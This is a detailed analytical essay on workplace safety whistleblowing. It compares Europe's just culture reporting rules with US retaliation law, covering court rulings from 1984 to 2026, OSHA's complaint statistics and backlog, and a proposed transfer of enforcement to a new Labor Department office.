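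The regulator may not start proceedings over an inadvertent violation that it knows about only through a report. If it has other grounds to open a disciplinary or administrative case, it may not use the report against the reporter. It can still take any action that safety requires, so it could restrict the reporter's license until she passes a test. The regulation's preamble states that someone who deliberately fails to make a required report, and is then mentioned in someone else's report, should lose protection and face penalties.

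Her greatest risk is criminal prosecution. The rule against state proceedings applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law," so a prosecutor can charge her if her country makes it a crime to endanger aircraft through negligence. It is less clear whether the prosecutor can use her report. Article 15 forbids authorities to make reports available in order to assign blame, but Article 16 lets each country decide whether to ban their use in criminal trials. The prosecutor may not need the report, because the radar data and voice recordings could prove the same facts. Passengers can also sue if national law allows it.

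Now suppose she had muted the collision alarm because it annoyed her, and then ignored a colleague's warning. That would probably count as serious disregard of an obvious risk, and she would lose her protections against both her employer and the regulator.

If her employer demotes her for the original mistake, she can complain to the national body, which may advise the authorities on remedies or penalties. The employer is not allowed to punish her for complaining, but the regulation does not give that body the power to restore her to her former position.

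### The official evaluation

The European Commission reported in *On the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020) that 11 member states had failed to properly designate a body to which employees could complain, five years after the regulation took effect. It called this the most significant shortcoming and opened infringement cases, one of which had closed by the time of the report while the others were pending. The Commission could not establish whether every organization had adopted internal just culture rules. It also found that in small companies colleagues could often guess who had made a report, even without a name.

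Annual reports to the central European database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. Most countries do not separate mandatory from voluntary reports, however, so these figures do not show how much of the growth came from voluntary reports. Some governments also told the Commission that collecting and processing reports left them little time to analyze them.

After the regulation took effect, the accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights. The Commission concluded only that the regulation had probably contributed to the fall. It was right to be cautious, because accident rates had been falling since 2014 and other safety measures were also in effect.

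Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025), two students at Lund University in Sweden, interviewed 13 European airline captains. They found that the captains generally liked the idea of just culture, but that it had not yet achieved its potential to increase reporting. The sample is too small to show how common those views are.

### Criminal courts

Critics object that a promise of no punishment means little if it does not bind prosecutors. Reporting apparently fell by half even though the Dutch controllers received no sentence. After an Italian court gave long prison sentences to a controller and three administrators over the 2001 runway collision at Milan's Linate airport, FlightGlobal similarly argued that the lesson for aviation workers was to "keep your head down."

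Confidential reporting may do little to protect employees from prosecution. In 2012 Swiss accident investigators published a report on an incident at Zurich airport, and in 2014 a prosecutor used it to charge a controller. According to SKYbrary, a district court acquitted the controller in 2016 and recommended safety improvements to the airport and the air traffic service. In 2018 a higher court found the controller negligent, and the controller appealed. The evidence came from a public investigation, so a rule that kept employees' own reports secret would not have prevented the charge.

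The European legislators answer that the regulation can achieve its aims without interfering unduly with national justice systems. They have good reason for restraint, since families of crash victims would find it hard to accept that a safety report had kept a death out of court. But that argument is strongest for accidents. Denmark's immunity protects honest reports of near misses and excludes accidents, so a country can encourage reporting without giving up trials over deaths.

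The Netherlands changed its law and has had a less certain compromise in place since January 2007. Prosecutors now bring cases against airlines, air traffic control and their staff only for intent or gross negligence that leads to an accident, a serious incident or danger, or to persistent violations. LVNL, the Dutch air traffic service, says in its *Safety Communication* that prosecutors keep their distance when an incident causes no injury or damage. But an article by Vermaas for the prosecution service describes a large grey area over which conduct belongs in court. Dutch controllers rely partly on prosecutors' discretion, while Danish controllers can rely on a statute.

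### Who decides what is gross negligence

An employer is usually the first to judge whether an error was honest, and it may have an interest in the answer. Blaming a controller for gross negligence is easier than admitting that the shift was understaffed. FlightGlobal reported that most reports to a voluntary system run by Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic coordination agency, came from pilots, which raised the worry that some controllers feared their employers or the courts.

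Abolishing the distinction between blameless and blameworthy acts would cause other problems. The psychologist James Reason wrote in the foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* that earlier "no-blame" policies had failed to deal with people who repeatedly and willfully took dangerous risks. According to the roadmap, employees would not find a blanket amnesty credible. Reason thought only about 10 percent of the actions that contribute to bad events deserve blame, so a fair employer would rarely have to punish anyone.

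The regulation limits the employer's freedom by setting a demanding test, requiring consultation with staff, and allowing the national body to ask to review the internal rules before they take effect. These safeguards are weaker than the American committee, where an employee representative and an FAA inspector take part in the decision on each report. Europe could require similar committees without changing its definition of just culture.

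Routine shortcuts are hard to report under either system. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* cites the psychologist Patrick Hudson's observation that most violations come from a desire to please, and describes rules that managers expect workers to break but enforce after an accident. Christensen warned that such deviations can become normal. A mechanic who skips a step every night to get airplanes out on time has knowingly broken a rule, so an American committee would have to exclude his report. The European regulation removes protection for "wilful misconduct" but does not define it. The mechanic therefore has good reason to keep quiet under both systems, although the airline needs to know that the whole night shift is doing the same.

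## How courts have defined protected activity and causation, 1984 to 2026

European law leaves employers and prosecutors to decide what counts as gross negligence. American retaliation statutes leave judges to decide how serious a concern must be and how large a part a report must play in a firing. Judges have decided these questions case by case since the 1980s, when appeals courts split over whether the nuclear law covered reports made only to the employer. Their rulings on protected activity still differ by statute, but the Supreme Court settled the main dispute over causation in 2024, in favor of workers.

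### How specific a concern must be

American Nuclear Resources, a contractor at a Michigan nuclear plant, fired Gregory Sprague less than two weeks after he started work on March 11, 1992. He was one of the technicians who kept objects from falling into the reactor cavity. On March 19, radiation protection workers from another employer waited too long to spray the cavity's walls, and airborne particles contaminated him. He complained to his supervisor about "the stupid RP's not knowing what they were doing." The next day, a radiation scan that normally took two minutes took two hours and gave abnormally high results. His supervisor said Sprague screamed at the radiation workers for an hour, which Sprague denied. Sprague asked them for a copy of the scan, and they gave him a more readable report with the same information. The supervisor decided to fire him that day.

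A Labor Department judge and the Secretary of Labor ruled for Sprague, but the Sixth Circuit reversed them in *American Nuclear Resources Inc v United States Department of Labor* (1998). The court held that a worker's acts must "implicate safety definitively and specifically" to be protected. Sprague had never said that his employer was breaking nuclear rules, ignoring safety procedures or taking unacceptable risks. He had complained about a single incident, and about people his employer did not control. The judges also believed that the supervisor had fired him for being rude.

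The judges also noted that later scans of the radiation workers found no hazard. That is a weak reason, because Sprague could not have known the results when he complained.

The court took its test from *Bechtel Construction Company v. Secretary of Labor* (1995), a case that a worker had won. The worker, a carpenter at the Turkey Point plant in Florida, had disagreed with his foreman about how to protect radioactive tools. The Eleventh Circuit held that his specific, repeated concerns amounted to a complaint, but added that general questions about safety would not.

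The Ninth Circuit went further in the case of David Sanders, a maintenance supervisor at a nuclear plant in Richland, Washington. The plant's owner, Energy Northwest, fired him in April 2011 after 19 years, according to the Eastern District of Washington's *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2014). He had objected to the severity level the plant gave a condition report about a possible breach of safety procedure involving access badges. The company said it fired him for improperly approving travel and daily expense payments to the father of his daughter's child, according to the National Law Review's *9th Circuit Dismisses ERA Whistleblower Retaliation Claim*.

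In *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that a single difference of opinion about one report's rating had too little connection to a "concrete, ongoing safety concern" to be protected. Judge Graber dissented, objecting that the majority had rejected the claim because managers had not overlooked, neglected or concealed the problem, a condition she thought wrongly narrowed the law. The full court declined to rehear the case, according to Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Affirms That ERA Protected Activity Must Have* (2016). Sanders had also suggested a cheaper badging procedure and argued that it would free money and staff for safety work. The trial judge rejected that argument, according to the Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*.

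Employers have a good practical argument for this result. Nuclear plant employees presumably disagree about condition report ratings all the time. If all these disagreements were protected, many employees would have a protected report on file, and the company would need clear and convincing evidence to defend an ordinary dismissal. But a severity rating is meant to show how seriously the plant should take a problem, so an employee who says a rating is too low is making a point about safety.

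The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board had applied the Sixth Circuit's test more generously in 2003. An employee named Kester told Carolina Power & Light that his supervisor had tried to blackmail him into taking the blame for falsified access clearances. According to the Department of Labor's *Nuclear & Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, the Board held that this report implicated safety because Kester's department was the first line of defense against unauthorized people entering the company's nuclear plants. Kester and Sanders both raised problems with plant access, but Kester reported falsification, while Sanders disputed how to classify a problem the plant had already recorded.

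### Whether the worker has to be right

Most of the statutes protect workers who were mistaken if their belief was honest and reasonable. The rail law's clause on hazards requires only good faith, which made a significant difference in Cody Ziparo's case.

Ziparo was a freight conductor for the railroad CSX in Watertown, New York. In early 2016 two supervisors pressed him to mark unfinished tasks as complete in the company's work-order system. The supervisors' bonuses depended on the system's figures. No federal law required the system, and it had no safety function. Ziparo refused. He said he repeatedly told them that the pressure was making the workplace unsafe because he and a colleague were too stressed to concentrate.

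A federal judge dismissed Ziparo's suit in 2020, reasoning that nobody could reasonably regard their own stress as a "hazardous safety or security condition." The Second Circuit reversed the next year. The court's *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation* (2025) explains that the clause protects a worker who sincerely believes a condition is hazardous, even if no one else in the same job would agree. The hazard can be a management practice rather than a physical defect.

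Congress could have required a reasonable belief for reports of hazards, as it did for reports of violations. Without that requirement, a railroad could fairly object that almost any complaint about an overbearing boss might count as a safety report, since sincerity is hard to disprove. Ziparo's worry about stress was plausible, though. About a month after he complained to the company's ethics hotline, he failed to return a track switch to its normal position, and a train damaged it. A train from the other direction could have derailed. He did not argue in court, however, that stress had caused the mistake.

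### Concerns raised as part of the job

Employers have argued that whistleblower protection does not cover employees who report faults as part of their job. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument for nuclear quality inspectors in 1984. Two years later, the NRC fined Duke Power for discriminating against quality staff at its Catawba plant, according to the Department of Labor.

In *Stone & Webster v. Herman* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit considered the case of an employee who discussed fire precautions with his fellow ironworkers at weekly safety meetings he held. The court said that whistleblowing must go through "prescribed channels," which a talk among co-workers might not do. It protected him because he had also raised fire safety with the employer's representatives, and his talk with the ironworkers was part of that series of communications.

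A worker's job duties can help their case, as Kester's did, but they can also weaken the proof of causation. An inspector who files reports every week will always have filed one shortly before a dismissal, so the timing is much weaker evidence of retaliation than it would be for a colleague who complained once.

### Refusals and the manner of protest

The statutes set most of the conditions for refusing work, but judges still have to decide whether a manager's reassurance is enough to end that right. In a 2004 case, a captain had told Hirst, the pilot who questioned his airplane's new weight limit, that the figure was correct. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the judge stressed that federal rules make the pilot in command the final authority on the flight, with a duty to ensure the aircraft is airworthy that cannot be delegated. That duty gave Hirst good reason to ask for the approval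 in writing.

Ziparo had refused to falsify records, but he sued under a clause that covers reports and not refusals. CSX argued that the supervisors had acted against him for refusing, not for complaining about safety. The Second Circuit answered that his refusal and his complaints were too closely intertwined to separate at that stage. It wrote that employers could easily escape liability if they could split a worker's conduct in this way. CSX also could not defend itself by showing that it would have punished him anyway for refusing to commit fraud. Its own investigators had found that the two supervisors told him to falsify records, and the company disciplined them both.

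A worker can lose an otherwise sound case by behaving badly. In *Dunham v. Brock* (5th Cir. 1986), an employer suspected that an employee had reported it to the NRC but also considered him disruptive. At a counseling session, the employee swore at his superiors, refused to change and dared them to fire him. The court upheld the dismissal. In *Lockert* (1989), the Ninth Circuit likewise held that disobedience justified a firing. But in 1991 it ruled for an employee named Pogue, who had filed seven internal safety reports and was often disrespectful.

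The employers in *Dunham* and *Lockert* won under the test that applied before the 1992 amendments required nuclear employers to prove their defense by clear and convincing evidence. The Administrative Review Board made that defense harder in *Speegle*, a 2014 nuclear case. It held that when judges ask what would have happened without the report, they must also disregard facts logically connected to it, such as the tension it caused. A company will therefore have more difficulty defending itself by citing a quarrel it provoked by ignoring a warning.

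However, the Secretary of Labor ruled in 1995, in *Collins v. Florida Power*, that the nuclear statute protects workers from unreasonable or arbitrary treatment only when it is retaliation for a protected act. The aviation law also does not let judges strike down a bad policy without proof of retaliation. NetJets, a private aviation company, required pilots to inform management before writing up safety problems. In 2011 the Board declined to decide whether that policy was lawful, because the pilot who challenged it had not proved that the company retaliated against him.

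### Whether the employer must have meant to retaliate

The industry statutes require a worker to prove that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. In rail cases, the appeals courts disagreed for a decade over whether this includes proving that the employer had a retaliatory motive.

In *Araujo* (2013), the Third Circuit held that a worker does not have to prove a retaliatory motive to show that a report was a "contributing factor" in a punishment. Congress had first used that test in the 1989 law for federal employees, to overturn decisions that required a report to be a significant or motivating factor. The Third Circuit also held that close timing between a report and a punishment could be enough to meet the worker's share of the burden of proof. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2019 that workers need not prove motive.

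In *Kuduk* (2014), however, the Eighth Circuit required some evidence of intentional retaliation and held that timing alone was not enough. The Seventh Circuit also required proof of motive, as did the Second Circuit in 2020. The Second Circuit reasoned that the law forbids railroads to "discriminate" against workers and that discrimination implies hostility. This reading protected railroads from cases based on coincidence, such as that of a worker who reports a hazard in March and is disciplined for breaking a rule in April.

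Workers had argued that a report contributed to their punishment if it started the events that led to it, for example by revealing their own misconduct. The Sixth Circuit rejected this theory in 2020, as the Administrative Review Board had recently done, according to Morgan Lewis' *Sixth Circuit Rejects Chain of Events Theory of Causation in Whistleblower Cases* (2020). The law firm advises that an employee who discloses their own wrongdoing in a report keeps some protection, but must show that the employer acted on the report and not just on what it revealed.

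### Murray v. UBS

The Supreme Court addressed motive in a case about mortgage securities. Trevor Murray wrote research for the bank UBS, and securities regulations required him to work independently of its traders. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew his reports. The supervisor had given Murray a strong review, but suggested to his own boss that the bank fire him or move him to the trading desk, where the rules would not require him to be objective. The trading desk declined to take him, and UBS fired him within about a month of his second complaint.

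A jury awarded Murray $903,300. The Second Circuit threw out the verdict in 2022 because the trial judge had not told jurors that they must find retaliatory intent. The securities and rail laws both use the burdens of proof from AIR21, the aviation law, so the court followed its own 2020 rail decision.

In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the Second Circuit, holding that a worker need not prove hostility because the two-step test is itself how courts find out why the employer acted. At the first step, the worker only has to show that the report contributed to the employer's decision. Justice Alito wrote separately that intent still matters, since the worker must show that the employer treated him worse because of the report. But the employer's reason need not be malicious. If a company moves a whistleblower to another job because it thinks he will be happier there,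 he has still lost his old job because of his report.

The justices left open whether the trial judge had been right to tell the jury that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit held, by two votes to one, that this instruction was too broad and set aside the verdict again. Jurors might have thought it was enough that whistleblowing generally tends to get people fired. They might also have counted effects that made the firing no more likely. For example, a report might lead a company to consult a lawyer before dismissing a whistleblower, which affects how the dismissal happens but does not help cause it.

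Judge Pérez dissented because she thought no reasonable juror would misread the instruction so badly. She pointed to a note in which the jurors asked whose decision counted as the bank's, which suggested that they were considering why UBS fired Murray, not whistleblowers in general. But the trial judge had called the case one of the closest she had seen, and in such a case even a small error in the instructions might decide the verdict.

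Murray asked the Supreme Court to take the case again, arguing that eight appeals courts had adopted the definition the Second Circuit rejected (*Murray v. UBS Securities Petition*, 2025). UBS urged the Court to decline the case or, if it took it, to set a higher bar for workers (Claims Journal, *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award*, 2025). In its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), UBS relied on the justices' own phrase, that a contributing factor must have "a share in bringing about" the punishment, and called the difference between the definitions pure semantics. Murray replied that a court would hardly have thrown out a jury's verdict over semantics (*Murray Cert Reply*, 2025).

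The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on November 24, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). According to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*, the trial judge ordered a full retrial the next February, but the two sides reached a settlement in principle, and she dismissed the case on March 12, 2026. Although the Supreme Court had earlier ruled unanimously for Murray, the case ended with no verdict in his favor still standing.

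The Second Circuit applied the 2024 ruling to railroads the day after the justices declined to hear Murray's appeal. It abandoned its 2020 requirement of retaliatory motive and held that close timing alone can be enough to show causation. CSX had fired Ziparo on July 15, 2016, after a hearing over the damaged switch at which one of the hostile supervisors presented the case against him. The court sent his case to a jury because the firing came about two months after his complaint, CSX admitted some hostility toward him, and it had dismissed only 6 of 17 employees accused of similar violations.

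CSX also argued that a worker who uses the kick-out to sue in federal court should have to prove that he would have kept his job but for the report. The judges rejected this, and every appeals court to decide the point has applied the same two-step test that is used at the Labor Department. Otherwise a worker would face a harder test because the department was slow.

Ziparo's case also suggests that the 2025 *Murray* ruling may change less than UBS hoped. The opinion in Ziparo's case, from a three-judge panel that included Pérez, repeats that a contributing factor must have an actual effect, but it lets a claim go to trial if the report contributed "in any way" to the firing, even slightly. The exact definition probably matters most in jury instructions.

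### One dismissal under both readings

Ines Kolbe, a fictional railroad engineer, emails her manager on March 24 that a new bridge bearing could slip in extreme heat. She says the design meets every standard. On April 20 she makes an arithmetic mistake in a load calculation, and trains that are too heavy cross an old bridge for two days. On May 15 a senior manager who knows about her email, but has never said anything hostile about it, fires her for the mistake. Over five years the railroad has dismissed four of the ten engineers who made comparable errors.

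Her email is protected under either reading, so the result depends on causation.

Under *Kuduk*, Kolbe would need evidence that the railroad intended to retaliate. The timing of her firing helps her but is not enough, and her own mistake came between the email and the firing. In a 2017 decision, the Eighth Circuit listed five facts it considered important in such cases, including whether the discipline was related to the report, whether an intervening event could justify it, and whether anyone hostile to the report took part. These three count against Kolbe, and the list did not include how the employer treated other workers. A judge would probably dismiss her case without a trial, so the railroad would not have to explain why it kept the other six engineers.

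Under the reading the Second Circuit adopted in 2025, the engineer has a fair chance of reaching a jury, because seven weeks is close timing and the railroad has disciplined people inconsistently. Her case is still weaker than Ziparo's, since nobody threatened her, and a judge could decide that her mistake broke the link between the email and the firing. Otherwise, the railroad must show that it is highly probable it would have fired her without the email. That would be hard to show, because it usually keeps engineers who make such errors. In Ziparo's case, the judges refused CSX's request to defer to its business judgment at this stage.

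If the railroad had fired all ten engineers, it would probably win even if jurors thought her email played some part. The employer in *Kuduk* also won on this ground, with undisputed evidence that it enforced its policy consistently. The current reading therefore makes weak cases harder to dismiss early, which costs employers money, but a company with consistent discipline can still defend itself.

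The result could also have been different if Kolbe had reported her own miscalculation. The railroad might then have learned of the error only from her report, and under the Sixth Circuit's 2020 ruling that alone would not prove causation.

### Dangers that break no rule

Rail workers have fared best in court when they could not point to a broken rule. Ziparo complained about stress from false entries in a system that no federal law required. In *Monohon* (2021), a BNSF railroad employee raised safety concerns about a seatbelt rule during a conference call with a supervisor, without reporting that anyone had broken it. The trial judge ruled for the railroad as a matter of law, but the Eighth Circuit reversed.

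Results in nuclear cases are mixed, and the decisions depend more on how concrete the concern was than on whether it involved a violation. Sanders lost even though the report he argued about concerned a possible breach of procedure. The carpenter at Turkey Point won because he was specific and persistent. In Sprague's case, the employer argued that only allegations of a violation are protected, but the Sixth Circuit did not go that far. It said he could have alleged, among other things, that the company was taking "unacceptable risks," which a worker can allege even if the plant follows every rule.

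In a 2017 decision that is not binding precedent, the Ninth Circuit applied *Sanders* to the catch-all at the end of the nuclear law's list, on which a pure hazard report depends, and upheld the dismissal of Richard Nelson's claim. An engineer whose calculations show that a lawful design will fail has a better argument than Nelson's loss might suggest, because a flaw in a plant's design is concrete and continuing. But none of these nuclear decisions involved a worker who conceded that the plant met every standard, and the First Circuit's 1989 statement that whistleblowing concerns departures from standards weighs against the engineer.

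Employers argue that regulators set standards to settle how much risk is acceptable, and that engineers who lose a technical argument should not gain special job security. Their concern is reasonable, but protecting the report would not reopen the argument, because the company could still keep its design. In aviation, a worker who cannot cite a broken rule has to rely on a rule that requires the company to manage hazards, as Karlene Petitt did in her case against Delta.

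## OSHA's record in investigating complaints, 2005 to 2026

Most retaliation complaints end at OSHA, usually with a dismissal, and never reach a judge. In fiscal 2023, the most recent year in OSHA's table of results by statute, the agency made 3,649 determinations. It dismissed 2,154 complaints, workers withdrew 562, and 868 ended in settlements. Another 42 workers used the kick-out to go to federal court. OSHA made a merit finding in only 23 cases, about one in 160.

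OSHA's whistleblower caseload has grown from 1,934 cases received in fiscal 2005, according to ISHN's *OSHA whistleblower claims* (2013), to 3,243 docketed, or accepted for investigation, in fiscal 2023. The share it dismisses has hardly changed. It was 58 percent for 2005 to 2014, according to Safety News Alert, and 59 percent in 2023. Merit findings fell from 2 percent of determinations in fiscal 2014, when there were 64, to 0.6 percent in 2023.

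### Results by law

The comparison below adds up OSHA's determinations from fiscal 2018 to 2023.

| | Determinations | Merit findings | Settlements | Dismissals | Withdrawals | Kick-outs | Merit or settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c) | 12,957 | 105 | 3,443 | 6,966 | 2,443 | 0 | 27% |
| Nuclear | 159 | 2 | 43 | 91 | 17 | 6 | 28% |
| Aviation (AIR21) | 484 | 13 | 81 | 330 | 60 | 0 | 19% |
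| Rail | 1,318 | 20 | 168 | 895 | 113 | 122 | 14% |
| Trucking | 1,946 | 27 | 436 | 1,226 | 201 | 56 | 24% |
| Food | 376 | 2 | 73 | 233 | 61 | 7 | 20% |
| All laws OSHA enforces | 19,003 | 203 | 4,570 | 10,808 | 3,097 | 325 | 25% |

OSHA counts both merit findings and settlements as positive outcomes for the worker, and by that measure a quarter of cases ended positively. The figures do not separate settlements that reinstate the worker with full back pay from those that provide only a small payment, which costs the employer less than a lawyer would.

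Merit findings, on the other hand, understate how many complaints are sound. An employer that expects to lose has good reason to settle before OSHA rules, especially under laws that let the agency order immediate reinstatement. The 203 merit findings probably came mostly from cases in which the employer refused to settle or the worker wanted more than the employer offered.

Many of the dismissed claims were surely weak, since filing is easy, but some were not. OSHA dismissed the complaint of Delta pilot Karlene Petitt, who later won before a Labor Department judge. Withdrawn complaints are just as mixed, because a worker may drop one after finding a better job, losing patience or realizing that the claim was hopeless.

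The differences between the laws are even harder to interpret. Section 11(c) of the general workplace safety law gives workers the weakest rights, yet 27 percent of its cases ended in a merit finding or a settlement, compared with 14 percent of rail cases. Part of the gap comes from the kick-out, which 122 rail workers used to go to federal court while OSHA still had their cases. Their claims were probably stronger than average, because most would have needed a lawyer willing to take them to court. If all 122 claims had succeeded, the rail figure would rise to 24 percent, the same as trucking.

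The rail law protects hazard reports more plainly than most, but its low rate does not show that such protection does little for workers. The figures do not record whether a worker reported a hazard, a violation or an injury, or why OSHA dismissed the complaint.

There are too few nuclear cases to compare. OSHA made one merit finding under the nuclear law in fiscal 2018, one in 2019, and none among its 71 determinations over the next four years. Between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2023, the nuclear complaints it docketed fell from 31 to 13, and rail complaints fell from 336 to 134. Complaints may have fallen because employers retaliated less or because workers stopped expecting OSHA to help.

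### What the auditors found

Determining whether OSHA decided complaints correctly requires reading the case files, because outcome rates cannot show it. Auditors have done this several times.

GAO reported in 2009 that workers had received a favorable outcome in 21 percent of cases, and perhaps only 19 percent after correcting for errors in OSHA's data. Both figures are slightly below the 25 percent rate for 2018 to 2023, but differences in record-keeping could explain a gap that small.

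In 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general compared OSHA's investigations with the steps auditors considered essential and concluded that about 80 percent had missed at least one. An incomplete investigation can still reach the right result, but skipped steps probably hurt workers more than employers. The employer already holds the personnel files and decides which managers speak for it, while a worker often depends on the investigator to find witnesses, such as a co-worker who heard a threat.

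OSHA later moved its whistleblower office out of the department that ran its inspections and had the office report directly to the agency's head, David Michaels. It also gave the office its own budget line. Safety+Health's *OSHA’s whistleblower program now reports directly to Michaels* described the change as part of a plan to strengthen enforcement.

The change did not fix the problem everywhere. In a later audit of OSHA's Region IX, which includes California, the inspector general found that 96 percent of investigations were incomplete and 88 percent were late. Results from one region can't be generalized to the whole country, especially since auditors often choose a region because of complaints about it. Still, Region IX was failing to follow basic procedure years after the 2010 audit had warned OSHA about the same problem.

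### Fiscal 2025

OSHA received 14,125 whistleblower complaints in fiscal 2025 and docketed 3,352 for investigation, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Some of the rest belonged with other agencies, and a revised online form now redirects people who choose the wrong agency. State agencies that run their own workplace safety programs completed 1,279 retaliation investigations.

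OSHA itself completed 3,245 investigations, 107 fewer than it docketed, so its number of open cases probably grew. But two temporary "Tiger Teams" worked on aged cases that had accumulated in some regions, and the backlog of the oldest cases fell by 24 percent. At the end of the year the average open case was 151 days old, down from either 184 or 187 days the year before (the budget document gives both figures).

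The 151-day average measures how long open cases have waited so far, which is less time than they will take to close. If cases arrived at a steady pace and each took 300 days, the average open case would be 150 days old. Closing a batch of very old cases also lowers the average, even if new cases move no faster. Still, the average exceeds the 30 to 90 days that Congress allowed for an investigation.

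OSHA's targets suggest it does not expect the improvement to last. It aimed for an average of 300 days in fiscal 2025 and easily beat that, but its fiscal 2027 target of 185 days is slower than it has already achieved. It planned to complete 2,574 cases in fiscal 2026, about a fifth fewer than the year before.

Workers whose section 11(c) complaints OSHA rejects can only ask the agency to review its decision. The average age of pending requests fell from 332 days to 85 in fiscal 2025, after OSHA introduced automated tracking and a new way of managing the reviews.

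The budget document also gives two staffing figures for the whistleblower program in fiscal 2025. One table, which a note describes as actual staffing, lists 141 full-time positions, while a five-year history on the same page lists 114. Both list 114 for fiscal 2026. If 141 is right, the program grew from 130 positions in 2024 and then lost almost a fifth of its positions in a year. If 114 is right, the cut came a year earlier, and OSHA reduced the age of its cases with a shrinking staff. Conn Maciel Carey, an employer-side law firm, used the lower figure when it wrote that staff had dropped from 145 in 2023 while the caseload rose. OSHA received about 24 new cases per position in 2025 by the higher staffing figure and 29 by the lower one.

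### The proposed Office of Civil Rights

The administration's budget for fiscal 2027 would move enforcement of the 24 statutes other than section 11(c), along with 38 positions and about $5.5 million, from OSHA to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. The office, with 110 positions in all, would also handle discrimination complaints from the department's own employees and enforce federal contractors' duties toward veterans and people with disabilities.

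OSHA's main argument is that cases under the other 24 statutes, which make up about 30 percent of its complaints, distract it from its own law. It says they have significantly increased processing times and so weakened its enforcement of section 11(c). The Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* adds that a separate office could more easily hire investigators with expertise in particular statutes, such as the complex financial ones.

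This argument has some merit. OSHA knows factory floors and construction sites, but it has no special knowledge of reactors or aircraft, and the question in a retaliation case is why the employer acted, as it is in a discrimination case. But the department also plans to cross-train employees across all the new office's programs, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of specialists. An investigator who also handles contractors' duties to veterans may not become an expert in the nuclear whistleblower law.

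Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for the Democrats on a House committee, told Bloomberg Law that the plan merely reshuffled responsibilities. If OSHA has too much work, he argued, Congress should give it the money to clear the backlog. He predicted that "those other cases are going to rot" in a smaller office with a fraction of the money.

The numbers only partly support him. With the fiscal 2023 caseload, the new office would have had 934 new cases, or about 25 for each of its 38 positions, while OSHA would have had 2,309, or about 30 for each of its remaining 76. So the plan would not leave the industry statutes short of staff compared with section 11(c). But the department concedes that the cases it wants to move may take longer to investigate, which would offset much of that advantage, and the transfer adds no investigators.

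Overlapping complaints may cause more trouble. A railroad mechanic fired for complaining about fumes in the shop and bad brakes on a locomotive could file under both section 11(c) and the rail law. One OSHA investigator can now handle both claims, but under the plan two offices might interview the same witnesses and reach different conclusions. Lawyers for employers raised this problem with Bloomberg Law. It would be worse for a worker without a lawyer, who might have to work out which office is responsible. The department has not explained how it would divide such cases.

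The Secretary of Labor can probably make the move without new legislation, because OSHA holds these powers only by the Secretary's delegation. The current delegation dates from 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *OSHA Boss Gets Boost*. Funding is less certain, because the plan depends partly on closing the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which polices federal contractors, and moving its remaining duties to the new office. Congress refused the White House's last request to defund the compliance office and gave it about $100 million for fiscal 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Funds Labor Watchdog Gutted of Core Antibias Powers* (2026).

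The House Appropriations Committee sided with the administration in June 2026, when it approved a bill with no money for the contractor office, according to DirectEmployers (2026). The bill would also cut OSHA's budget by $52.4 million, a slightly larger cut than the administration had requested, according to Safety+Health's *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing its own spending bills on November 16, more than six weeks into the fiscal year.

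OSHA was still handling rail cases that fall. On October 2, Occupational Health & Safety reported OSHA's order against Union Pacific over the lightning warning. An employee who files a complaint during a transfer would keep the same rights and deadlines, because the statutes set them, but the complaint could be delayed while cases and investigators change offices.

### Hearings and appeals

The Labor Department judges who hear objections to OSHA's findings are also short of time. In fiscal 2025 they received 631 cases in the category that includes whistleblower complaints and closed the same number, leaving 725 open. The category also includes wage disputes and other labor cases, so the figures for retaliation alone are lower.

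The department calls this a 14-month "pendency," which matches the time the judges would need to clear the open cases at that year's pace. It expects pendency to reach 20 months by the end of fiscal 2026 and 22 months a year later. The main cause is an increase in injury claims from civilians who work on American military bases abroad, which the same judges hear. New claims of that kind went from about 1,500 in fiscal 2019 to nearly 8,800 in fiscal 2025. In one year, the number of positions Congress funds for the department's judges and appeal boards fell from 228 to 196.

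The Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals of the judges' decisions, took an average of 8.8 months per case in fiscal 2025. That is much faster than in the period GAO studied in 2009, when some appeals had taken more than five years. But appeals to the Board rose from 58 in 2023 to 94 in 2025, and the Board closed only 73 that year. It expects its average to reach 12 months. Most of these appeals concern retaliation.

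According to the Department of Labor, federal courts have upheld more than 95 percent of the Board decisions appealed over the past ten years. The rate is high partly because an appeals court asks whether the evidence could support the Board's findings and does not weigh the evidence afresh. The rate covers wage and visa cases as well as whistleblower cases, but the Board is still the last realistic chance for a worker or an employer to win on the facts.

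A case that goes through all three stages can easily take more than two years. Rail and trucking workers can use the kick-out to avoid waiting for all three stages, but aviation workers cannot.

### Constitutional challenges to the judges

Employers can also argue that the Labor Department's judges should not decide these cases at all. Three court rulings bear on that argument, but none involved a retaliation complaint.

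In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that administrative law judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission were officers of the United States, so the President, a court or the head of a department had to appoint them, not the commission's staff. The ruling is no longer much of a threat to the Labor Department, because the current Secretary has appointed or reappointed all of its judges and the Secretary also appoints the members of the Board.

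*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) is more serious. The Supreme Court held that the commission could not use its own judges to impose fines for securities fraud, because the claim resembled a common-law fraud suit and the Seventh Amendment therefore gave the defendant a right to a jury. An employer could argue that the same reasoning applies to a claim for back pay and damages over a firing. The Ninth Circuit supported part of that argument when it compared the claim of Walter Tamosaitis, the Hanford engineer, to a wrongful-dismissal suit.

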